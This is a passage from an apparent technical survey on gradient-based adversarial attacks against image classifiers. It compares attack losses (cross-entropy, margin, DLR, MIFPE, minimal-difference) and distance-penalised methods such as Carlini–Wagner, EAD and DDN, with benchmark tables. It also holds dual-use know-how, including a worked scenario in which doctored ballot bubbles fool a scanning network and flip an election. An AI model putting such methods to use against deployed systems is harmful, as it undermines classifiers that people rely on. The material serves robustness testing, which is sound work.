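| ResNet-20 (with borderline marks) | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| | Margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Three-layer network (with borderline marks) | Cross-entropy | 100% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| | Margin | 100% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| CaiT, a vision transformer (with borderline marks) | Cross-entropy | 100% | 50.0% | 9.0% | 0% |
| | Margin | 100% | 50.0% | 9.2% | 0% |

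A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the whole image, so 100% accuracy at that budget must mean the attack is broken. Accuracy also cannot rise from 16.8% to 64.7% as the budget grows if the attack is working. On the transformer, where gradients remained usable, the two losses gave almost identical results, so the margin loss hardly weakened the attack where cross-entropy already worked.

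The error could matter in practice. Mahmood and colleagues work through a two-candidate race with a two-point lead in which 12% of voters leave the contest blank. If the machine misreads 10% of the doctored bubbles, and three in ten voters whose ballots it then rejects for having too many marks submit them anyway, the result flips. (Printing and scanning destroyed much of the pattern in their physical tests, though some of the networks remained vulnerable.)

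### When rivals take turns

In a targeted attack, the target class has to score higher than every other class, but the targeted margin loss, $\max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t$, pushes down only the highest-scoring of the other classes at any moment. In *Constrained Gradient Descent*, Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022) found that this made some attacks alternate between the same classes. In one attack on CIFAR-10 with class 7 as the target, lowering class 8 put class 9 in the lead, and vice versa, so class 7 never scored highest. This pattern was common. On one defended network, 226 of 512 images had some budget at which the prediction switched to the same class at least ten times, and on another network 265 did.

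Their minimal-difference loss pushes down every class that is ahead of the target:

$$\sum_i \max(0,\ z_i + \tau - z_t)$$

The constant $\tau$ is tiny and breaks ties. With ship as the target, cat is ahead by 21 and dog by 1, so the loss is 22. Its gradient for cat, dog and ship is (1, 1, −2), while the targeted margin's is (1, 0, −1). Classes already below the target add nothing to the loss, so the attack doesn't try to lower them further. Once the target leads, the gradient is zero and the attack stops improving. This is fine for measuring success within a budget, but not for an attacker who wants a confident error.

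Lin and colleagues set $\tau$ to 10⁻¹⁵, which suits 64-bit arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so adding 10⁻¹⁵ to a logit near 1 has no effect. A tester therefore needs a larger constant.

With this loss, APGD found on average between 0.5% and 12.3% more successful targeted inputs than with other losses, depending on the dataset and network. The formula has no obvious use in an untargeted attack, which needs only one wrong class to score higher than the correct class.

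### Rescaling the logits

Cross-entropy fails on the cat picture because the logits are far apart. Shrinking them before the softmax directly addresses this. Dividing (20, 0, −1) by 20 gives (1, 0, −0.05), which the softmax converts to probabilities of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.20, and the gradient again includes the cat logit.

In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) divided the logits by the largest absolute logit and multiplied them by a constant the tester chooses. Their loss, Jitter, also replaces cross-entropy with the Euclidean distance between the rescaled probabilities and the correct answer, and adds random noise to the model's output so that the attack explores more wrong classes. On one network whose logits were all close to zero, accuracy under attack was 52.34% with cross-entropy, and adding only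 rescaling lowered it to 18.29%. Switching to the Euclidean distance lowered it by another 0.16 points, and adding the noise lowered it to 7.54%. So rescaling can help when logits are too small as well as when they are too large.

Yu and Xu's version is called MIFPE, for minimising the impact of floating-point errors. It divides by the gap between the two largest logits, recomputed at every step:

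$$\log p_y\!\left(\frac{T z}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}, \quad T = 1$$

The attacker must treat $\Delta$ as a fixed number when computing the gradient. Otherwise, in a two-class problem, the rescaled gap would always be 1, so the loss would be constant for every correctly classified input and the gradient would vanish. Even with $\Delta$ fixed, the loss is a poor measure of the attack's progress. Logits of (2, 0, −0.1) and (20, 0, −1) both give −0.54, although the network is much closer to a mistake in the first case. A tester who uses MIFPE should therefore track progress by the margin.

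MIFPE fixes underflow, but Yu and Xu also credit it with reducing smaller rounding errors, which they blame for the failures of cross-entropy on networks with modest gaps. This second claim is hard to believe, because at a gap of 10 between two classes, rounding changes the true class's gradient component by less than 0.1%. They also repeated the attack on the TRADES network in 64-bit arithmetic, where rounding errors are hundreds of millions of times smaller. The measured robustness barely changed, though the extra precision should have fixed the problem if rounding were the cause. Rescaling more likely helps because it changes how the gradient divides its weight among the rival classes. Shrinking large gaps spreads the weight out, and stretching very small ones concentrates it on the closest rivals.

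They also argue that losses such as the margin loss are less effective because they ignore most of the logits. To show this, they used underflow to zero out the contributions of the lower-ranked classes one by one, and the attack grew weaker as fewer classes contributed. But zeroing out more classes required multiplying the logits by a larger factor, which also concentrates the weight on the closest rival class, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

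Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, replaced $T = 1$ with a value $t^*$ derived from the same theory of rounding error, and called the result T-MIFPE. While the model is still right, $t^*$ is the value that makes $\frac{t}{\Delta}(1 - p_y)$ as large as possible:

$$t^* = \frac{\Delta\, B (B-1)}{-S}, \qquad B = \sum_j e^{t^*(z_j - z_{(1)})/\Delta}, \quad S = \sum_j (z_j - z_{(1)})\, e^{t^*(z_j - z_{(1)})/\Delta}$$

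Since $t^*$ appears on both sides of the equation, a program has to solve for it numerically. For the cat picture it is about 1.43, which gives a cat probability of 0.68. The cat component of the gradient becomes 8% larger than with $T = 1$, but a sign step discards the gradient's magnitude, and the balance between dog and ship hardly changes, so the improvement should be small.

### Experiments that change only the loss

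Yu and Xu tested each loss on more than 30 defended networks using the same attack, a 100-step PGD with shrinking steps and momentum (which carries over part of the previous step). The 2025 paper repeated many of these tests with a different schedule for shrinking the steps. The table shows robust accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The last column gives the lowest accuracy Yu and Xu list for each network, which comes from an ensemble of attacks with at least 4,900 steps.

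| Network and $L_\infty$ budget | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE, 2023 | MIFPE, 2025 | T-MIFPE, 2025 | Lowest listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, digits, 0.3 | 93.06 | 93.19 | 93.63 | 92.88 | 93.08 | 93.07 | 90.85 |
| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.22 | 53.27 | 53.27 | 53.08 |
| Fast adversarial training, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45.75 | 45.81 | 46.89 | 43.57 | 43.57 | 43.57 | 43.21 |
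| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.06 | 40.15 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 20.47 | 20.17 | 20.30 | 19.16 | 19.40 | 19.34 | 18.95 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 4/255 | 32.16 | 32.24 | 32.80 | 29.60 | 30.06 | 30.08 | 29.22 |

The choice of loss barely matters on the digits, where every version leaves accuracy about two points above the lowest listed. On the colour photographs, MIFPE usually lowers accuracy by one to three points more than cross-entropy does and comes within half a point of an attack that takes 49 times as many steps. The loss also matters more than refinements such as momentum and shrinking steps. On one CIFAR-10 network, adding both lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points, while switching from cross-entropy to MIFPE lowered it by 2.

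T-MIFPE barely improves on MIFPE. Its largest gain in the 2025 table is 0.19 points, or 19 of the 10,000 images in CIFAR-10's test set, and Yu and colleagues used a single random seed. It was slightly weaker than MIFPE on both ImageNet networks. On several networks, the original MIFPE with the 2023 step schedule beat T-MIFPE with the 2025 schedule, so the schedule mattered more than the new constant. The 2025 figures for cross-entropy, margin and DLR are identical to the 2023 figures despite the different schedule. Yu and colleagues probably reused them, which would mean that the comparison with those three losses mixes two schedules. They also derived a $t^*$ for targeted attacks but did not test it.

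The figures for MIFPE, T-MIFPE, Jitter and the minimal-difference loss all come from the people who proposed them. Others have independently compared the three older losses: cross-entropy, margin and DLR. Schwinn and colleagues ran APGD with each on 19 defended CIFAR-10 networks. The margin loss left the lowest accuracy on 12 of them, cross-entropy on 4 and DLR on 3. On the fast-training network, accuracy was 45.83% with cross-entropy, 45.95% with margin and 47.05% with DLR, very close to Yu and Xu's figures. On most networks, the accuracies with the best and worst of the three differed by no more than about four percentage points.

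Two of the 19 networks account for the large differences. One had very large logits and kept 19.12% accuracy when attacked with cross-entropy, 0.10% with the margin loss and 0.05% with DLR. The other had logits close to zero and kept 52.33%, 47.78% and 21.33% against the same three attacks. A tester can't tell from the accuracy figure whether a new defence has very large or near-zero logits, which is the best argument against relying on cross-entropy alone.

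Lin and colleagues made a similar comparison for targeted attacks before proposing their own loss. With 100 steps of APGD, the margin loss beat cross-entropy and DLR on six of seven CIFAR-10 networks and on their ImageNet network.

Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, give figures for APGD with cross-entropy and with DLR on three ResNet-18 networks. DLR was the stronger on all three, leaving 57.61% against 58.39% on CIFAR-10, 28.85% against 33.55% on CIFAR-100, and 27.34% against 29.36% on ImageNet. The ImageNet network seems to be one that Yu and Xu also attacked, since its design and clean accuracy are the same, and they got 27.40% and 29.30%. (Yu and Xu list 18.95% as the lowest figure for that network, which is also their entry for a CIFAR-100 network and looks like a copying slip. Le and colleagues got 25.26% with AutoAttack, so MIFPE's 25.40%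 was nearly as good.)

No single loss is best in every case, and attacking with two losses takes only twice as much compute as attacking with one. The margin loss and some form of rescaled cross-entropy are a sensible pair, and an input counts as a failure of the model if either attack succeeds.

### A lower loss is not the same as more errors

It is tempting to use the attack loss itself as a measure of robustness and call the model with the lower worst-case cross-entropy the safer one. Le and colleagues prove that this goes wrong for every loss that a gradient attack could use. They write losses so that a higher value is worse for the model, and ask when ranking models by worst-case average loss always gives the same order as ranking them by robust error. It does so, across all datasets and budgets, only if the loss has the form

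$$\ell = b_y + a \cdot [\text{the model is wrong}], \qquad a > 0$$

where the bracket is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and $b_y$ may depend on the true label but not on the model. Such a loss gives every correct answer with the same label the same value, no matter how confident the model is. Cross-entropy, margin, DLR and the hinge loss all vary with confidence, so none of them qualifies. The losses that do qualify are flat on both sides of the decision boundary and have no gradient to follow.

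A small two-class example shows how much worst-case cross-entropy can disagree with robust accuracy. Model A classifies 100 inputs correctly, but with a margin of only 0.01 everywhere within the budget, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.688 on each. Model B gets 90 of them wrong by a margin of 0.01, with a cross-entropy of 0.698 each, and the other 10 right with near certainty, with a cross-entropy of almost 0. B's average is 0.628, so it ranks as more robust by worst-case cross-entropy, although its robust accuracy is 10% and A's is 100%. Le and colleagues prove that for any budget above zero, a model with nearly zero robust accuracy can score better than a perfect one on each of cross-entropy, margin and DLR. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that cross-entropy and classification error rank in opposite orders.

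That theorem is about comparing models, but a related problem arises when attacking a single model. Le and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Robey and others showing that the input with the highest cross-entropy within the budget may still be classified correctly, even when another input within the budget would be misclassified. Suppose the attacker can reach only two outputs for the cat picture, (0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.1, −10). The first gives cat a probability of 0.36 and a cross-entropy of 1.03, and the model still answers cat. The second gives cat a probability of 0.48 and a cross-entropy of 0.74, and the model answers dog. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first, so the attack fails even though the second would have succeeded.

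The margin for the same two outputs is 0.1 and −0.1, so an attacker who minimises it picks the second. In general, the lowest margin within the budget is below zero exactly when the model can be made to prefer a wrong class, so a perfect search for the lowest margin would find an error whenever one exists. Real searches take a limited number of gradient steps and get stuck, which is presumably why cross-entropy still performed best on 4 of Schwinn and colleagues' 19 networks.

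## Adding a distance penalty and setting its weight

The margin alone doesn't limit the size of the change, so Carlini and Wagner used it as the classification term in a weighted sum. Their attack became the standard one of this kind. It looks for the smallest $L_2$ change that makes a classifier choose a target class $t$:

$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot \max\left(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t,\ -\kappa\right)$$

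The inner expression is the targeted margin at $x+\delta$, and the outer maximum keeps the classification term from falling below $-\kappa$. Once the target leads by $\kappa$, the term is constant and has no gradient, so the optimiser can only reduce the distance. With the default $\kappa = 0$, this happens as soon as the target's score equals the highest score among the other classes.

### What the weight does in one dimension

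Suppose the input is a single number and the target class trails its rival by $3 - 2\delta$. Any change of at least 1.5 succeeds. With $\kappa = 0$, the attacker minimises

$$\delta^2 + c\cdot\max(3-2\delta,\ 0)$$

Before the boundary, the slope is $2\delta - 2c$, so if $c$ is below 1.5, the minimum is at $\delta = c$ and the attack stops short of the boundary and fails. If $c$ is 1.5 or more, the minimum is at $\delta = 1.5$, because beyond the boundary the second term is zero and any further change only adds distance.

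A smooth alternative to the cut-off term is $\log(1+e^{3-2\delta})$, which approaches zero but never reaches it. With two classes, this is the cross-entropy of the target. The attack now needs $c = 3$ to reach 1.5, and at $c = 30$ it overshoots to about 2.66, because the model's growing confidence in the target keeps lowering the loss. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) say the advantage of the margin term is that it is zero once the attack has succeeded, so the optimiser works on distance alone.

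The best change also depends on the form of the distance penalty. If the penalty is $|\delta|$ instead of $\delta^2$, each unit of change up to the boundary adds 1 to the penalty and lowers the weighted classification term by $2c$. The best change is therefore zero when $c$ is below 0.5 and the full 1.5 when $c$ is above 0.5.

| $c$ | Square and cut-off | Square and smooth term | Absolute value and cut-off |
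|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 (fails) | 0.36 (fails) | 0 (fails) |
| 1 | 1.00 (fails) | 0.80 (fails) | 1.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.06 (fails) | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 30 | 1.50 | 2.66 | 1.50 |

The cut-off column gives exact minima, so it doesn't show the problems a very large $c$ causes for an optimiser that moves in steps. At $\delta = 1.49$ with $c = 100$, the slope is about −197, so plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 jumps to 3.46 and then moves back by only 2% per step. With many pixels, a large $c$ can also lead the optimiser to a part of the boundary that is further away than necessary. Carlini and Wagner explain that it makes the first steps greedy, so they follow whichever direction lowers the classification term fastest and ignore distance.

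### Searching for the smallest weight that works

For these reasons they look for the smallest $c$ at which the attack succeeds. On MNIST, they ran the attack with values of $c$ from 0.01 to 100. Below 0.1 it rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger changes. For 70% of images, the change at the smallest successful $c$ was within 5% of the best one found at any $c$, and for 98% it was within 30%.

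A binary search finds this value. Suppose it starts at 0.01, multiplies $c$ by ten until an attack succeeds, and then repeatedly halves the interval between the largest failure and the smallest success. In the one-dimensional example, the attack would fail at 0.01, 0.1 and 1, succeed at 10, 5.5, 3.25, 2.125 and 1.5625, and then fail at 1.28. After nine complete attacks, the search has narrowed the threshold to between 1.28 and 1.56. The attacker keeps the smallest successful change from all nine.

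### Keeping pixels valid

Each pixel also has to stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to ensure this:

1. Projected descent takes a step and then clips the pixels, as PGD does. This can upset optimisers with momentum, because the clipped input is not the one that their running averages describe.
2. Clipped descent lets the variables go out of range and clips them only inside the classification term. A variable that has drifted to 1.3 then gets no gradient from that term, since moving it to 1.2 leaves the clipped pixel at 1.
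3. A change of variables replaces each pixel with a function that can't leave the range:

$$x + \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w)+1\right)$$

The attacker optimises $w$, which can be any number. The same step in $w$ moves a pixel less as the pixel nears black or white. For example, a pixel of 0.9 corresponds to $w = 1.10$. Adding 1 to $w$ raises the pixel to 0.985, and adding 5 instead raises it to 0.999995. A pixel of exactly 0 or 1 would require an infinite $w$, so the attacker uses a factor slightly larger than one half.

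Image files add another restriction because they store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A tester who doesn't round to whole numbers may report changes that no image file can hold. But rounding can undo an attack that stops right on the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner round the result and, if that spoils the attack, repair it by changing one pixel value at a time.

### Seven classification terms compared

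They chose the margin after an experiment on 1,000 random MNIST cases. For each loss and each way of keeping pixels valid, they ran 20 search steps over $c$, running the Adam optimiser for 10,000 steps at each value. The table gives the mean distance and, in brackets, the success rate for randomly chosen targets. The $p_i$ are probabilities, the maxima run over every class except the target, and softplus is the smooth function $\log(1+e^u)$.

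| Loss | Change of variables | Clipped | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$: cross-entropy of the target | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| $f_2$: $\max(\max p_i - p_t,\ 0)$ | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| $f_3$: $\text{softplus}(\max p_i - p_t) - \log 2$ | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| $f_4$: $\max(0.5 - p_t,\ 0)$ | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| $f_5$: misprinted (see below) | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
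| $f_6$: $\max(\max z_i - z_t,\ 0)$ | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| $f_7$: $\text{softplus}(\max z_i - z_t) - \log 2$ | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

The means cover successful attacks only, so the 3.22 for $f_2$ is not better than the 3.47 for $f_6$, which succeeded on every image. The clearest result is that the three losses built directly on probabilities, $f_2$ to $f_4$, often failed. The tanh substitution has no visible advantage over simple projection for the losses that worked, though both did better than clipping.

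The text accompanying these results calls cross-entropy the worst loss and states that the best and worst differ by a factor of three. The table shows a smaller gap for cross-entropy. Attacks using it never failed, and their mean distance for random targets was 4.35, 25% more than the 3.47 for the logit margin. The gaps of a factor of three or more are between the logit margin and the losses on probabilities.

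Even 25% may be too high. The distances appear to be squared, since the paper's main results give 1.76 for the same attack on digits with random targets, and 1.76 squared is 3.10. If so, the changes made with cross-entropy were only about 12% larger when measured by distance before squaring.

Two of the formulas are also wrong as printed. The printed $f_1$ is 1 minus the cross-entropy of the target. Minimising that would push the target's probability down, so the code behind the 100% success rate must have used something else. The printed $f_5$ is $-\log(2p_t - 2)$, which is undefined because $2p_t - 2$ is never positive. The most likely correction is $-\log(2p_t)$, which drops below zero when the target's probability passes one half. This is cross-entropy minus a constant, which doesn't affect the gradient, so $f_1$ and $f_5$ should then have given nearly the same distances, but they gave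 4.35 and 3.58. I would not use this experiment as evidence against cross-entropy in a weighted sum.

### Why no fixed weight suits some losses

Carlini and Wagner attribute the failures to how much the gradient changes during an attack. A fixed $c$ works only if the classification term and the distance keep roughly the same relative importance throughout, which they don't when the loss is built on probabilities. If the target trails by 14 logits, its probability is about $8 \times 10^{-7}$. That probability rises at a rate of $p_t(1-p_t)$ per logit of gap closed, which is also about $8 \times 10^{-7}$. When the two classes are level, the rate is 0.25, some 300,000 times larger. The attacker therefore needs a $c$ of about a million to leave the starting point, but that $c$ is far too large near the boundary.

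Their measurements fit this account. When they let $c$ range from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$, the average $c$ for $f_4$ was $10^6$. The target's logit, by contrast, changes almost linearly along the straight line from the clean image to the attacked one. The margin's gradient therefore stays fairly steady, and one value of $c$ can work for the whole attack.

They extend the explanation to cross-entropy, where it doesn't hold. In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) prove that the gradient of the target's cross-entropy has full size while the model is confident in another class, and vanishes only once the model is confident in the target. The gradient with respect to the target's logit has size $1 - p_t$, which is almost exactly 1 at a logit gap of 14 and 0.5 when two classes are level, a difference of a factor of two rather than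 a million. The main risk with cross-entropy is the overshoot in the one-dimensional example, which a search for the smallest $c$ keeps small.

Ozbulak and colleagues also argue that cross-entropy makes faster progress at the start than losses on logits. This is true of a loss that only raises the target's logit, but the margin loss has the same gradient as cross-entropy at that stage, since both lower the current class's logit and raise the target's.

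### Asking for a confident mistake

Raising $\kappa$ makes the attack continue past the boundary. In the one-dimensional example, $\kappa = 1$ moves the stopping point from 1.5 to 2, and the smallest $c$ that reaches it also rises to 2. The extra distance is useful in attacks through a surrogate, because the surrogate's boundary differs slightly from the target model's.

Carlini and Wagner tested this with two digit classifiers, each trained on half of the training data. The share of attacked images that also fooled the second model rose steadily as $\kappa$ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. Because $\kappa$ is measured in logits, a value that suits one network may be trivially easy to reach on another, or unreachable.

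They also used the attack against defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. The defence's inventors had reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the margin attack succeeded on every image. Distillation had made the logits nearly a hundred times larger, which caused the rounding failures of cross-entropy described earlier.

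Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no protection. For random targets, the mean distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The change the attacker needed on CIFAR-10 was noticeably larger with distillation, but still small.

### Penalties for other distances

The same recipe fails if the penalty is simply $\|\delta\|_\infty$, because only the largest entry of $\delta$ then has a gradient. With changes of 0.50 and 0.49 to two pixels, the penalty pushes down the first and leaves the second free to grow. One step later their roles may be reversed, and the optimiser swings back and forth. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold $\tau$:

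$$\min_\delta\; c\cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(|\delta_i| - \tau,\ 0)$$

The paper omits the absolute value, but without it negative changes would go unpenalised. With $\tau = 0.45$, the penalty pushes both pixels equally. The threshold starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% each time the attack brings every change below it.

For sparse changes, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, add an $L_1$ penalty to the original loss. EAD stands for elastic-net attack, after a statistical method that mixes the same two penalties:

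$$\min_\delta\; c\cdot f(x+\delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives back the Carlini–Wagner loss. A squared penalty makes the first tiny change to a pixel almost free, so nearly every pixel moves a little. An absolute-value penalty charges the full rate from the start, and pixels that contribute too little stay as they were. The toy detector from the first section shows the shift. Its score of 0.6 falls by 3 per unit of change in the first feature and by 4 per unit in the second, and these are the cheapest changes that bring it to zero:

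| $\beta$ | Size of the two changes | $L_1$ | $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.072, 0.096 | 0.168 | 0.120 |
| 0.3 | 0.048, 0.114 | 0.162 | 0.124 |
| 0.9 or more | 0, 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

To solve the problem for a network, Chen and colleagues take a gradient step on everything except the $L_1$ term and then shrink each pixel's change by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.001$, a change of 0.020 becomes 0.019, and a change of 0.0008 becomes exactly zero.

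They also tried the tanh substitution with Adam, but $\beta$ had little effect. Raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.001 cut the mean $L_1$ distance on digits from 22.63 to 17.40 with the shrinking step, but only from 22.46 to 22.42 with tanh. They blame the substitution, but a simpler explanation is that the two methods were solving different problems. The textbook version of the algorithm shrinks by $\beta$ times the step size, whereas theirs, as printed, shrinks by $\beta$ itself. At their initial step size of 0.01, this makes the $L_1$ weight 100 times the stated one. With the stated weight, the $L_1$ penalty on a typical digit is about 0.02, compared with a squared $L_2$ distance of about 4, so the penalty should barely change a correct solver's result. A value of $\beta$ copied into another optimiser will probably need retuning.

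EAD finds a different kind of change from the Carlini–Wagner attack. The table compares the two on random targets, where both succeeded every time. The EAD figures are for $\beta = 0.001$ and the successful change with the smallest $L_1$ distance.

| Dataset | Attack | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 22.46 | 1.97 | 0.514 |
| | EAD | 14.11 | 2.21 | 0.768 |
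| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 13.62 | 0.39 | 0.044 |
| | EAD | 6.07 | 0.61 | 0.170 |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 232.2 | 0.71 | 0.030 |
| | EAD | 40.9 | 1.60 | 0.293 |

On ImageNet, EAD cuts the $L_1$ distance by more than 80% but makes the largest change to any pixel about ten times bigger. A defence tuned to one distance can miss such changes. Xu and colleagues cite a follow-up experiment in which EAD still fooled models trained to resist $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ attacks.

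EAD's changes also transferred better from an ordinary digit classifier to a distilled one. EAD's best transfer rate was nearly 99% (at $\kappa = 50$), compared with nearly 88% for the Carlini–Wagner attack (at $\kappa = 40$). But Carlini and Wagner had reported 100% for their attack at that setting, so the size of EAD's advantage is uncertain.

### What the search costs

Twenty searches of 10,000 steps come to 200,000 gradient computations for one image and one target, as many as 2,000 PGD runs of 100 steps. Later users cut this down. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, allowed nine searches of up to 10,000 steps, stopping each early when it no longer improved. They compared this with two ways of spending about 100 steps, after tuning the learning rate and the starting $c$ for each dataset.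 These are the results for untargeted attacks:

| Dataset | Gradients used by the full search | Mean $L_2$, full search | Mean $L_2$, four searches of 25 steps | Mean $L_2$, fixed $c$, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54,007 | 1.40 | 1.74 | 1.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36,009 | 0.154 | 0.192 | 0.173 |
| ImageNet | 21,309 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 0.99 |

The full search took more than 35 hours for 1,000 ImageNet images on one graphics card. The short versions took far less time, but on ImageNet they produced changes two to three times as large, which would make the network look two to three times as robust.

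Another drawback of fixing $c$ is that no single value can suit every image. Rony and colleagues found that the best $c$ for individual digits ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of 65,536, and that networks trained to resist attacks often needed larger values. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attacks, mentions fixing $c$ as a way to speed up the attack, but doing so can lower the success rate. When Rony and colleagues aimed at the hardest target class for each digit, the attack succeeded 31.7% of the time with 100 steps at a fixed $c$, 69.9% with four short searches, and 100% with the full search. A tester who fixes $c$ should therefore report the success rate next to the mean distance, because the mean excludes failed attacks.

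Even the full search doesn't guarantee the smallest change. Carlini and Wagner reported a mean distance of 0.32 for their attack on ImageNet, against 0.91 for DeepFool, an earlier attack that has no $c$. Rony and colleagues attacked the same network design and found DeepFool's mean distance to be smaller, at 0.38 against 0.47 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, though DeepFool failed on 1.5% of images. The implementations may account for much of the disagreement, because Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool, and Rony and colleagues ported the Carlini–Wagner attack to different software.

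In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues limited every attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network combined. They had to shorten the Carlini–Wagner search to fit, and the attack did not make the top five for $L_2$ on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The Foolbox library's version of EAD came fifth for $L_1$ on both datasets. The version in another library, ART, was among the five worst on CIFAR-10. It used about five backward passes for every forward pass, compared with one in Foolbox's version, so it completed far fewer steps before reaching the limit.

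That limit puts any attack with a long search at a disadvantage. When allowed its full search on digits, the Carlini–Wagner attack used 54 times as many gradients as Rony and colleagues' attack, which needs no $c$, and found slightly smaller changes (a mean of 1.396 against 1.424).

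## Fixing or shrinking the distance without a penalty

The weighted sum needs a search for $c$ because the right balance between distance and logits varies by image and is not known in advance. A fixed-budget attack needs no $c$ because it sets a hard limit $\varepsilon$ on the distance. Its loss contains only the classification term, and PGD's projection step keeps the change within $\varepsilon$.

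In the earlier one-dimensional example, the target class trails its rival by $3 - 2\delta$, so any change of at least 1.5 succeeds. With a budget of 1, PGD pushes $\delta$ to 1, the target still trails by 1, and the attack fails. With a budget of 2, PGD pushes $\delta$ to 2 and the target leads by 1, but the change is a third larger than necessary. A distance penalty would have pulled $\delta$ back towards 1.5, whereas the hard limit has no effect on changes within the budget.

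The fixed-budget problem is still the easier one because, as Rony and colleagues explain, a simple projection can enforce a limit on $\delta$, but no simple projection maps an input onto the set of inputs that a network misclassifies.

A tester who wants the smallest change can rerun a fixed-budget attack with different budgets. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues double the budget after a failure or halve it after a success until the outcome changes, then bisect, for ten runs in total. Starting from 1, this search would try 1, 2 and 1.5 in the example and happen to reach the answer on the third run. A success at budget $\varepsilon$ immediately proves that the smallest change is no larger than $\varepsilon$, while in a search for $c$ the attacker has to measure the result to get such a bound. But searching over budgets still takes many runs, which several newer attacks avoid by adjusting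 the limit or the weight as they go.

### DDN: a limit that follows the boundary

Rony and colleagues call their attack DDN, for decoupled direction and norm. Each step has three parts:

1. Rescale the gradient to length 1 and take a step of length $\alpha$ against it: $\delta \leftarrow \delta - \alpha \nabla L / \|\nabla L\|_2$.
2. If the previous input already fooled the model, shrink the limit to $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$. Otherwise raise it to $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$.
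3. Rescale $\delta$ to length exactly $\varepsilon$, then clip the pixels to the valid range.

This approach removes both $c$ and the distance penalty. The gradient determines the direction of the change, and a yes-or-no check on the model's answer determines the length of the change.

With the published settings (a starting limit of 1 and $\gamma = 0.05$), the limit in the one-dimensional example grows by 5% per step and reaches 1.551 at the ninth step, where the attack first succeeds. The limit then drops to 1.474, where the attack fails, and rises to 1.547, where it succeeds again. Each pair of steps multiplies the limit by $0.95 \times 1.05 = 0.9975$, so the successful changes shrink slowly, reaching 1.502 at step 35. The attack returns the smallest successful change it found.

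DDN uses cross-entropy, which is less troublesome here than in a weighted sum. Cross-entropy has no upper bound and could swamp a distance penalty, but there is no penalty to swamp. Its gradient can also grow by orders of magnitude during an attack, which the rescaling takes care of. (Rescaling can't rescue a gradient that has rounded to exactly zero, so the two-class failure described earlier remains possible.)

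The image format guides the choice of $\gamma$. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit image is a change of 1/255 in one pixel value, and with rounding the attack must reach a length below 1.5/255 to find it. If the length starts at 1, a hundred reductions are enough when $\gamma$ is at least about 0.05.

The table compares 100 steps of DDN with the full Carlini–Wagner search, which uses tens of thousands, for untargeted attacks and mean $L_2$ distances.

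| Dataset | DDN, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner, full search |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.456 | 1.396 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.150 | 0.154 |
| ImageNet | 0.383 | 0.469 |

DDN failed on 0.4% of the ImageNet images and none of the others. It took under ten minutes to attack 1,000 ImageNet images, instead of more than 35 hours. With the hardest target class for each digit, 100 steps of DDN always succeeded, while 100 steps with a fixed $c$ had mostly failed.

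### FMN: the same idea for other distances

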